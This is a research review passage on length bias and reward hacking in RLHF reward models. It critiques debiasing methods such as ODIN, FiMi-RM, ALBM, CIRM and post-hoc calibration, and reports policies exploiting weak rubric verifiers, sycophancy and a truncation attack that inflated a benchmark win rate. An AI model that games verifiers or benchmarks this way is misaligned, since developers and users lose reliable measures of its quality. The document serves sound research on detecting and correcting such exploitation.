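With the length correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 41.9% under the concise instruction and 51.6% under the detailed one. The remaining difference may be legitimate, since a very brief answer can leave out something useful. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people compare models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

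*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method's regression needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check that it has them. If a policy always writes long answers, the regression can't determine whether it wins through length or quality. The correction also includes a weak penalty on $\phi$, which tends to attribute such unclear cases to quality. Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to counter an attack in which cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The penalty reduced the win rate under attack to 12.2%. Prompting the policy for answers of different lengths would supply the missing variation.

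### Comparing the reward with stronger judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared the reward used in training with scores from stronger judges as training progressed. Each prompt has a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the answer. A language model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the verifier accepts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier in some runs and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics but did not influence training.

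Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly accepted and measured how many the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the verifier newly accepts it, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three judges reject it. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the estimate cautious.

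| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

For the policy trained with the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, this policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

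Testing the verifiers before training would have given some warning. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, compared with 92.1% for gpt-oss-120b in both subjects. VerifyBench would have been a poor substitute for this test, because the two verifiers' scores differ by only three points on it. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 94.0% on VerifyBench but agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of medical criteria. Checking a short answer against a reference is evidently much easier than deciding whether a long answer meets a detailed criterion.

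The verifiers' mistakes resemble those an overlap shortcut would produce. In 21% of the wrongly accepted cases, the verifier had checked only whether the answer addressed the right topic. In another 33%, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. The strong verifier made far fewer mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

The researchers also found a fault that better verification can't remove. When the panel of judges used the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

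The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Criteria that ask for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A longer answer has more chances to meet the first kind and loses little under the second, so the rubrics can favour length even if no criterion rewards it directly. Answers grew much longer during training and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this link is a correlation, which they didn't test by changing the weights.

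Running a panel of judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so they also proposed a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes answers after being given the rubric, and a program compares how probable those answers are with and without it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown the rubric. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. It can help decide when to stop training, but it would not reveal a bad rubric, because it only tracks how well the policy has learned to follow that rubric.

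Researchers can also compare judges with and without the rubric before training, using answers selected by best-of-$n$. If judges with the rubric increasingly favour the selected answers as $n$ grows, while judges without it increasingly reject them, the rubric is probably at fault. The judges may still share blind spots, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't treat their panel as ground truth. People therefore need to read at least a sample of the answers, including some on which all the judges agree.

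## Removing the length preference from a reward model

A developer whose reward model overrates long answers can change the training data, change the training objective, or correct the scores afterwards. Most methods try to make scores unrelated to length. This is the right goal only if quality is also unrelated to length, which is doubtful because very short answers often leave out something necessary.

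### What it costs to ignore length

A simple model shows what is at stake. Let $q$ be the quality of an answer and $\ell$ its length, both measured in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. If both are normally distributed, then

$$q=\rho\,\ell+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e,$$

where $e$ is the part of quality that length can't predict. The best possible reward with no correlation to length is $e$ itself. It ranks two answers in the wrong order with probability $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 10% for $\rho=0.3$ and 20% for $\rho=0.6$. These mistakes remain even if the reward model judges everything else perfectly.

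A reward that gives length too much weight, such as $q+b\ell$, also misranks some pairs. With $\rho=0.3$, the error rate is about 20% if $b=1$ and about 6% if $b=0.2$. Removing all correlation with length would bring both rates to about 10%, which improves the strongly biased reward but makes the slightly biased one worse.

### Changing the training data

RRM (robust reward model training; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends the random re-pairing that Singhal and colleagues tried. It adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt. Both answers come from the same pool, so the longer one wins about half of the added pairs. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs and the developer adds one new pair for each of them, that share falls to 55%. RRM also adds pairs in which neither answer fits the prompt and labels them as ties, which trains the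 reward model not to favor an answer for its length alone.

Because RRM keeps the original labels, it doesn't require quality to be independent of length. A preference for longer answers can therefore remain, whether or not it is justified. The added pairs mainly teach the reward model to recognise off-topic answers, which a policy rarely produces during training.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) uses counterfactual pairs to target length more directly. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at B's length without changing its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, its earlier preference probably came from length, so the researchers add a training pair in which B is preferred to the shortened A. They also add pairs in which the original A is preferred to a version of the same length with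 different content.

They applied this to 50,000 pairs from a large public preference collection, with nearly ten rewrites of each kind per pair. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the preference, and 47% of pairs met this criterion. The biased pairs yielded about 412,000 new training examples.

This approach doesn't assume that longer answers are no better on average, only that a rewrite can change length and keep the content. Several details weaken it:

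- Two answers have the "same" length if they fall into the same of five bins. One bin runs from 98 to 204 tokens, so one answer can be twice as long as the other.
- The new labels come from a reward model's reactions, not from people. The paper names this model only as OpenLLaMA-3B, a plain language model. If nobody had trained its scoring layer, many of the reversals would be noise.
- Some of the altered answers aren't worse. In one example, the altered version of an answer about a singer's albums adds the titles of two of his hits. Training on this pair would teach the reward model to dislike correct detail.

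Retraining may have removed the reward model's length bias largely by removing most of its preferences. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, but guessing would score 50%. On the original RewardBench, where guessing also gets about 50%, the retrained model scored between 49% and 53% in all four categories. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49%.

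The debiased reward model did learn something, since it scored 46% on the factual questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. A policy trained on it had a length-controlled win rate of 37% against Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 19% for a policy trained on the original reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter. Kim and colleagues see this as proof that the policy benefits from the cleaner reward. But a reward model that scores close to chance on a general benchmark shouldn't nearly double a policy's win rate, so either the benchmark doesn't measure what the reward model learned or part of the gain has another cause.

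### Reweighting the pairs that cause the bias

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues kept the original pairs and labels but changed how much each pair counts. They first trained a reward model in the usual way. Next they sampled many slightly different versions of its weights and recorded two things for each version, its loss on every training pair and its loss on parts of RM-Bench. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss $\phi$ to a training pair with loss $\ell_j$ is

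$$\chi_j(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell_j-L\big],$$

where $L$ is the average training loss. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also do well on RM-Bench's hard cases, the covariance is positive and $\chi_j$ is negative. Giving that pair more weight should then lower the loss on the hard cases.

The researchers wanted the reward model to do better on the hard cases and worse on the easy ones, where the right answer has the richer style. They used a matrix calculation to turn this target into one weight per training pair, then retrained the model with those weights.

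| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1 |

The version with 15 targets sets a separate target for each subject area. Normal accuracy, where both answers have the same style, hardly changed in either version, so the reward models mainly relied less on style and didn't become much better at recognising correct content.

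The easy and hard accuracies, converted to log-odds, imply that rich style originally added about 1.13 points to the score and correctness added 0.82. With three targets, these estimates fell to 0.38 for style and 0.65 for correctness. The finer version, with 15 targets, removed less of the bias, leaving the style estimate at 0.71, but the correctness estimate barely changed, at 0.81.

Patterning makes no general assumption about how length relates to quality. It takes its target for how much style should count from a benchmark, so it is only as good as that benchmark. RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, so the RewardBench 2 scores are more independent evidence, and both versions lost accuracy there. The weights can be reused, though, since those computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters and, to some extent, in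 a Llama model.

### Two experts or two heads

Other methods keep the data as it is and give the length preference a separate place to go. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models side by side. The main expert had 7 billion parameters. The "bias-only" expert had 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input. The researchers expected a small, fast-learning model with a blurred view of the text to pick up simple cues like length and leave the rest to the main expert. The combined reward is proportional to the product of the two outputs:

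$$\hat r(x,y)\;\propto\; r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\cdot r_{\text{bias}}(x,y).$$

When the longer answer wins and the bias-only expert already predicted this, the main expert learns little from the pair. It therefore learns mostly from pairs where length doesn't predict the preferred answer, much as in length-regularised DPO. Policy training uses only the main expert.

With a policy based on Alpaca, ordinary PPO raised mean answer length from 513 to 689, while PPO with the main expert raised it to 586, removing about 60% of the growth. Human raters preferred the policy trained with the main expert to the one trained with ordinary PPO 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

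The training doesn't tie the small, bias-only expert to length, though. The method in effect assumes that whatever is easy to learn is a bias. When Shen and colleagues varied the model size, the bias-only expert came within a point of the main expert's accuracy at every size, reaching 66.7% against 67.5%. Always picking the longer answer would be right in only about 58% of pairs from this kind of data. The bias-only expert had evidently learned much more than length, and some of what it kept the main expert from learning may have been useful.

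ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a single reward model with two output layers, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, adopt the same design and write the central part of the loss as

$$\big|\rho(r_Q,\ell)\big|-\rho(r_L,\ell),$$

where $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the two heads' scores and $\rho$ is the linear correlation with length. Minimising this pushes the quality head's correlation towards zero and the length head's towards one. Another term keeps the two heads' weights from pointing in the same direction. ODIN discards the length head before policy training.

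This design assumes that quality and length are uncorrelated, so it also sends any justified correlation to the discarded head. It can also miss a length preference if it computes the correlation over a batch of answers to different prompts, as in the version by Bu and colleagues. Suppose two answers to one question have 100 and 200 words and score 1 and 2, while two answers to another have 300 and 400 words and score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation over all four is zero, yet the longer answer scores one point higher on both questions. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent this, because it ignores any constant added to all scores for the same prompt.

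Later researchers have retested ODIN with different models and data.

| Test of ODIN | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B on WebGPT | 62.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's HH data | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemma2-9B on Anthropic's HH data | 66.4% | 67.8% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B on RewardBench | 48.6% | 49.6% |

The WebGPT result comes from Bu and colleagues, the two HH results from Zhao and colleagues, and the last from Kim and colleagues. ODIN lost accuracy only on WebGPT. Reward models learn little from WebGPT apart from length, so removing length leaves them few other cues. HH seems to offer more.

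Results for policies are mixed too. With best-of-8 selection, ODIN raised the length-controlled win rate from 68.3% to 71.4% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 63.5% for Gemma. In PPO on WebGPT, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. Kim and colleagues report a much worse outcome, but they trained the ODIN policy with different software and settings from the others, so their comparison is weak evidence about ODIN.

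### Fitting the shape of the bias

A correlation of zero rules out only a linear relationship. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words score 0, 1 and 0, the scores have no linear correlation with length, although length determines them completely. This matters because extra length tends to raise a reward model's score sharply for short answers and hardly at all for long ones, as Zhao and colleagues observed.

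Their method, FiMi-RM, therefore learns the curve. After normal training, a network with only about 6,400 parameters learns to predict the reward from the number of tokens. The reward model then trains on

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}+\big|\rho\big(r,\,\hat r(\ell)\big)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual preference loss and $\hat r(\ell)$ is the reward that the small network predicts from length. The two models take turns, eight steps each, so the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

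| Policy and training | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-8 | 68.3% → 72.6% | 638 → 543 |
| Gemma2-9B, best-of-8 | 62.9% → 66.7% | 756 → 534 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 58.6% → 62.2% | 1,089 → 757 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 58.8% → 67.4% | 1,285 → 999 |

The gains are consistent, but the curve contributes little to them. When the researchers replaced the small network with a straight line, the best-of-8 win rate was still 71.7%, and the answers were even shorter, at 501 characters. A single win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between 71.7% and the network's 72.6% could be noise. The baseline also differs between two of the paper's tables, at 68.25% in one and 69.25% in the other. A polynomial curve did worse than no correction.

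FiMi-RM makes the same assumption as ODIN, and the assumption matters more when the fit is better. The small network learns everything that length predicts about the reward, including any part that reflects real quality, and the penalty removes all of it. On a more varied dataset, the win rate rose by 4.6 points while answers became only 2% shorter, so the method can help without shortening answers much.

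DIR, an information-theoretic method from 2026, penalises the mutual information between the score and length, which is zero only if the two are completely independent. This measure would therefore also detect a case that FiMi-RM's curve misses, in which long and short answers have the same average score but the scores of long answers vary more. DIR thus makes the strictest version of the independence assumption. The penalty removes a real difference if good long answers are better than good short ones and bad long answers are worse than bad short ones.

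### Letting the prompt decide

Bu and colleagues reject the assumption. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a longer answer, they argue, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct one. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps the length head and adds a third one that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

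$$r(x,y)=r_Q(x,y)+w(x)\,r_L(x,y).$$

Suppose a longer answer scores 0.5 points higher on the length head. With $w(x)=0.8$, it gains 0.4 points, and with $w(x)=0.1$, only 0.05.

The researchers tested ALBM on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, against ODIN and the balanced data that Singhal and colleagues had tried.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
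| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% |

These figures imply that people preferred the longer answer in about 59% of pairs. The ordinary reward model picked it in about 74%, ODIN in 48%, and ALBM in 60%, which is close to the human rate. The correlation between ALBM's scores and length over the whole test set was only −0.02, so a developer who looked only at that correlation would have missed that ALBM still picked the longer answer more often than the shorter one.

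ALBM doesn't consistently improve on an ordinary reward model. It was more accurate on a set of HH dialogues (65.1% against 63.4%) but less accurate on Stack (59.1% against 60.7%). With two other base models, it was less accurate by 1.2 and 0.3 points. It beat ODIN and balancing in every test. The policy trained with ALBM won 37% of comparisons with the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 28%. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the other policy and 198 before PPO.

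The tests don't establish that the third head recognises which prompts call for length. The researchers call a pair "length-sensitive" if people preferred the longer answer and "length-neutral" otherwise, so the division depends on which answer won, not on the prompt. A separate comparison on forum questions suggests that ALBM's reliance on length follows the human pattern, but it covers only four categories: academia, cooking, baking and law.

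A more basic problem is that the third head learns from the same labels as the rest of the model, so it learns when people prefer longer answers, whether or not that preference is justified. If annotators favour long solutions to mathematics problems because they can't check the short ones, ALBM will learn to reward length on those problems.

### Subtracting the expected score

Retraining a reward model takes time and access to its weights. The oldest alternative is to subtract a fixed amount per token or character, which works for any reward model that returns a number. A fixed penalty, however, ignores how strongly a particular model favours length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates this from the scores. It assumes that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

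$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+g(\ell).$$

To estimate $g$ at a given length, the method uses locally weighted regression, which fits a line to the scores of answers of similar length and gives the closest lengths the most weight. The corrected score is the original minus this estimate. If answers of about 100 words average 2.0 points and answers of about 300 words average 3.5, the method subtracts about 2.0 points from a 100-word answer's score and about 3.5 from a 300-word answer's.

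| Answer | Words | Score | Expected at that length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 2.6 | 2.0 | +0.6 |
| Long | 300 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −0.1 |

The long answer has the higher score, but it is slightly below average for its length, while the short one is well above. The correction therefore reverses the ranking. The reversal is right if answers of every length are equally good on average. But if one point of the 1.5-point rise reflects better answers, only half a point is bias, so the long answer should score 2.9 and the original ranking was correct.

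*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* retested local regression and a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character on two reward models, the 2-billion-parameter GRM and the larger FsfairX. The table includes these methods and the paper's own, CIRM. It shows accuracy on RM-Bench and roughly how many points a richer style adds to the score, estimated in the same way as for patterning.

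| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 1.02 |
| with fixed penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 0.80 |
| with local regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 0.06 |
| with CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | 1.02 |
| with fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 0.58 |
| with local regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | −0.50 |
| with CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 1.06 |

Local regression almost completely removed GRM's preference for rich style but gave FsfairX a preference for plain style instead. Both models' overall accuracy stayed within a point of its uncorrected value. On the original RewardBench, local regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, so how well a correction works depends on the answers being scored.

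### Switching off neurons and measuring overlap

CIRM, short for causal intervention for reward models, changes the reward model's internal activity instead of its final score. The researchers ran 500 RewardBench examples through the model and recorded how strongly each neuron, or internal unit, responded at the end of the answer. They then looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with one of five features: length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap with the prompt. When scoring new answers, they set those neurons to their median values. The comparison between two answers $x_1$ and $x_2$ becomes

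$$r(x_1,m^*)-r(x_2,m^*),$$

where $m^*$ stands for the fixed values. The answers can still differ in every other neuron, but no longer in these. The intervention affects 1.7% of GRM's neurons and less than 0.1% of FsfairX's.

The method treats a neuron as biased if its activity correlates strongly with length. But if detailed answers are usually long, a neuron that responds to useful detail will also correlate with length, and fixing it removes the reward model's preference for detail along with its preference for length.

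CIRM loses almost no accuracy, which the researchers present as its advantage over methods that improve on one kind of case by getting worse on another, but it also changes little. On RewardBench, FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs in which the better answer was longer and 77.9% of those in which it was shorter. With CIRM, it was right on 95.3% and 78.0%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points. Local regression narrowed it to 7.5 points.

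The researchers also used the corrected reward models to label training pairs for DPO. They tested four combinations of two policies and two reward models. The fixed penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate in all four, and CIRM gave the highest win rate without length control in three.

In this study, overlap is the fraction of an answer's tokens that also occur in the prompt. It does not measure similarity to a reference solution. If the question is "How many eggs are left?", the answer "25 eggs are left" has an overlap of 3/4, while "84 minus 59 makes 25" has an overlap of zero, although it contains more of the reasoning. A reward that favours overlap could therefore encourage a policy to restate the question.

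There is only weak evidence that the reward models prefer answers that overlap more with the question. The chosen answer had the higher overlap in 55.5% of the DPO pairs labelled by GRM and 54.6% of those labelled by FsfairX. This could be because answers that stay on topic repeat some of the question. On RewardBench, FsfairX was more accurate when the better answer had less overlap (82.5% against 79.5%), the opposite of what a preference for overlap would produce.

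Length and overlap are also linked. Overlap is measured as a share of the answer's length, so a short answer that repeats three words of the question has a higher overlap than a long one that repeats three. That may be why the length penalty, which doesn't use the prompt, raised FsfairX's accuracy on pairs with a high-overlap winner from 79.5% to 86.7%. CIRM left that figure at 79.5%. CIRM also barely changed the shares for the labelled pairs, which became 56.0% for GRM and 54.2% for FsfairX. Leaving overlap out of the intervention slightly raised the length-controlled win rate of a policy trained with FsfairX's labels. Measuring overlap is useful, but these results give no reason to think that CIRM reduces a reward model's reliance on it.

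### When longer answers really are better

ODIN, FiMi-RM, DIR and local regression treat any relationship between length and score as bias. CoLD's joint training does the same for single steps. The two-expert method and CIRM don't state this assumption, but they can also discard useful signals that correlate with length. Counterfactual pairs need only a faithful rewrite. ALBM and patterning let length affect the score, using people's choices or a benchmark to set how much.

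The table splits the test pairs by which answer people preferred, to show where each method loses accuracy. It lists the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrected reward model.

| Method and test | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN, WebGPT | −25.6 | +25.1 |
| ALBM, WebGPT | −11.0 | +17.6 |
| ODIN, HH (Gemma) | −4.1 | +9.1 |
| FiMi-RM, HH (Gemma) | −11.8 | +18.8 |
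| FiMi-RM, HH (Qwen) | −7.1 | +8.8 |
| Fixed penalty, HH (Gemma) | −1.5 | +4.2 |
| Fixed penalty, RewardBench (FsfairX) | −1.7 | +7.2 |
| Local regression, RewardBench (FsfairX) | −1.7 | +8.0 |

If the longer answer is better in 58% of pairs, a method must gain about 1.4 points in the right-hand column for each point it loses in the left-hand one, or overall accuracy falls. ODIN on WebGPT and FiMi-RM with Qwen fall short of this ratio. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy wasn't real, because the uncorrected model got many of those pairs right by favoring the longer answer. They are probably correct about some of the pairs, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

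The right-hand column also matters more during policy training, when the policy can learn to write longer wrong answers. This may explain why FiMi-RM improved Qwen policies even though it slightly lowered the reward model's accuracy on stored pairs.

In this table, local regression and the fixed penalty lose the least relative to what they gain, but local regression overcorrected the same reward model on RM-Bench. The fixed penalty has to be tuned for each reward model. With a penalty of 0.001 points per character, FsfairX chose the longer answer in 41% of the DPO pairs and GRM in only 26%, probably because GRM's scores span a smaller range. Neither the two-expert method nor RRM appears in the comparisons by Bu, Kim, Zhao and their colleagues or in the CIRM study, so it is unclear how these two methods compare with the newer ones.

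For problems with known answers, developers could avoid part of the difficulty by estimating the expected score from correct answers only. If correct answers in the example above average 3.0 points at 100 words and 3.5 at 300, the correction for the extra 200 words is half a point instead of 1.5. The rest of the rise came from short answers being wrong more often, and a sound reward should keep that difference. The smaller correction would no longer penalise long answers for being right more often, but it could still remove too much, because correct answers can also differ in useful detail.

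## Corrections that overshoot or create a new shortcut

A correction can bring its target measure close to zero and still make the reward worse. It may overshoot, so that the reward model starts to penalise correct long answers, or it may remove the preference for length while the policy changes in another harmful way that nobody is measuring.

### When the bias changes sign

Fein and colleagues found overshoot, or something close to it, in their grade-school mathematics test, where expanding the correct answer greatly helped DeBERTa. The table gives the share of pairs in which each of the five reward models preferred the correct answer to a short wrong one. The last column shows the gap after the researchers' own correction.

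| Reward model | Short correct answer | Expanded correct answer | Gap in points | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |

All five models have a length bias, but only the old DeBERTa model favours long answers. The AllenAI model preferred the wrong answer in 19% of pairs when the correct one was short and in 44% when it was long. Averaged over the five models, the gap is only −4.8 points, because the opposite biases largely cancel out.

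Fein and colleagues link the reversal to the four recent models' training data, which was curated against verbosity. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because nobody compared the same model trained on curated and uncurated data, and the recent models differ from DeBERTa in many other ways. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the expanded answers, and if it introduced mistakes or confusing passages, a capable reward model should score those answers lower. The recent models' scores still rise with length across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, so they don't penalise length everywhere. The local regression result is clearer evidence of overshoot because it compares one reward model, FsfairX, before and after the correction, which turned its preference for rich style into one for plain style.

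### Removing a direction

The researchers' remedy works inside the reward model. Just before computing a score, the model represents the answer as a list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over the expanded correct answers and over the short correct ones, then took the difference and scaled it to length 1. The result, $p$, is a linear probe, a direction that separates long answers from short ones. The correction removes this direction:

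$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha=1$ removes it completely. Both answers in each pair are correct, so $p$ should not encode correctness, though it may encode useful explanation.

Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum, $r=w^\top h$, in which case the correction subtracts $\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$ from the score. Because $w^\top p$ is positive in a model that rewards length and negative in one that penalises it, the same procedure can correct either bias. If $w^\top p$ is −0.5, and $p^\top h$ is 1 for a short answer and 4 for its expanded version, length lowers the short answer's score by 0.5 points and the long one's by 2. Removing $p$ eliminates this 1.5-point difference.

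The gap shrank for every model, though the reduction for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on expanded answers fell to 46.6%. Its scores no longer favor longer answers, but they still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss, but their five-point margin is generous. The correlation between length and score on that benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa and rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. A developer who wanted a correlation of zero would have rejected the correction for the AllenAI model, although it closed three quarters of the gap in the arithmetic test. With best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

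The same method did harm when applied to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a user's wrong suggestion in 36.5% of the cases it had otherwise gotten right. Removing the agreement direction lowered this to 16.0%. But the share of cases in which a correct suggestion fixed the model's own mistake also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%, a loss that measuring only harmful agreement would have missed.

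### Neutral overall, biased within each prompt

A correction can overshoot when length bias is measured across different prompts, which can also make ODIN miss a preference for length. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while the answers to another have 300 and 400 words and both score 2. Neither prompt shows any length bias on its own, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.4 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line from the scores makes their overall correlation with length zero, but the longer answer to each prompt then scores 0.4 points lower than the shorter one.

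*Reward Bias Substitution* found this pattern when it retested local regression on the same five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the mean absolute correlation across prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, all four recent models ended up with a negative correlation, and three of those correlations were further from zero than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five models ended up with a positive correlation. Length-controlled win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one case.

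### When a length penalty changes something else

The paper mainly argues that removing one exploitable feature from a reward leaves the pressure to exploit the others. Flaws such as verbosity, overconfidence and sycophancy are correlated, so suppressing one can make the policy rely more on the rest. The paper calls this reward bias substitution.

To demonstrate this, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general prompts, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran four random seeds for each value of $\lambda$. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA consists of factual questions without answer options.

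| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers dropped when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers and left multiple-choice accuracy intact, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points. The runs without a penalty had no such drop, so training on the reward model alone didn't cause it. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda=8$ is 29% to 52%.

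The evidence that the pressure moved to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 24 points at $\lambda=0$ and 43 points at $\lambda=8$. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence for only four. The wider gap could therefore be mostly a loss of accuracy from too strong a penalty.

The proposed mechanism is that reward models penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues' results support this for the reward model used here. Of two versions of the same wrong answer, the one that began by admitting uncertainty got the higher score from Skywork-Llama-8B in at most 10% of cases on each of four question sets. Yet training without a length penalty did not raise confidence. The length penalty could also discourage hedging, because hedging adds tokens. At $\lambda=8$, a ten-token hedge loses 0.8 points regardless of how the reward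 model scores it. A run with the length penalty and no reward model would help separate the two explanations.

### When to expect substitution

The paper also works out a simple case. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that these features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, and that the KL penalty has a fixed strength $\beta$. If length had a positive weight $g$ in the reward, removing it changes the average of another feature $j$ in the optimal policy by

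$$\Delta_j=-\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},j),$$

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's own answers. If confident answers tend to be short, the covariance is negative and the policy becomes more confident. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence stays the same. If confident answers tend to be long, removing the reward for length lowers both. The formula applies to true quality too, which falls if the policy's longer answers tend to be better.

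*Reward Bias Substitution* counts any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even a decrease. In the example behind its central proof, the other spurious feature becomes weaker, which many readers would consider a benefit. The proof doesn't depend on this terminology. It shows that the same reward model with the same correction can produce a success, a substitution or an overcorrection, depending on the starting policy. Scores on a fixed test set aren't enough to distinguish these outcomes, even if the true quality of every test answer is known, because the outcome depends on the covariance across the policy's own answers.

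Substitution is more likely when the amount of selection is fixed, as in best-of-$n$. Suppose that quality, length and confidence are independent, vary equally and count equally in the score. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is then about 1.02 standard deviations above average on each. Removing length from the score raises this to 1.25 for both quality and confidence, although neither is correlated with length. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can have a similar effect, because it enlarges the remaining differences.

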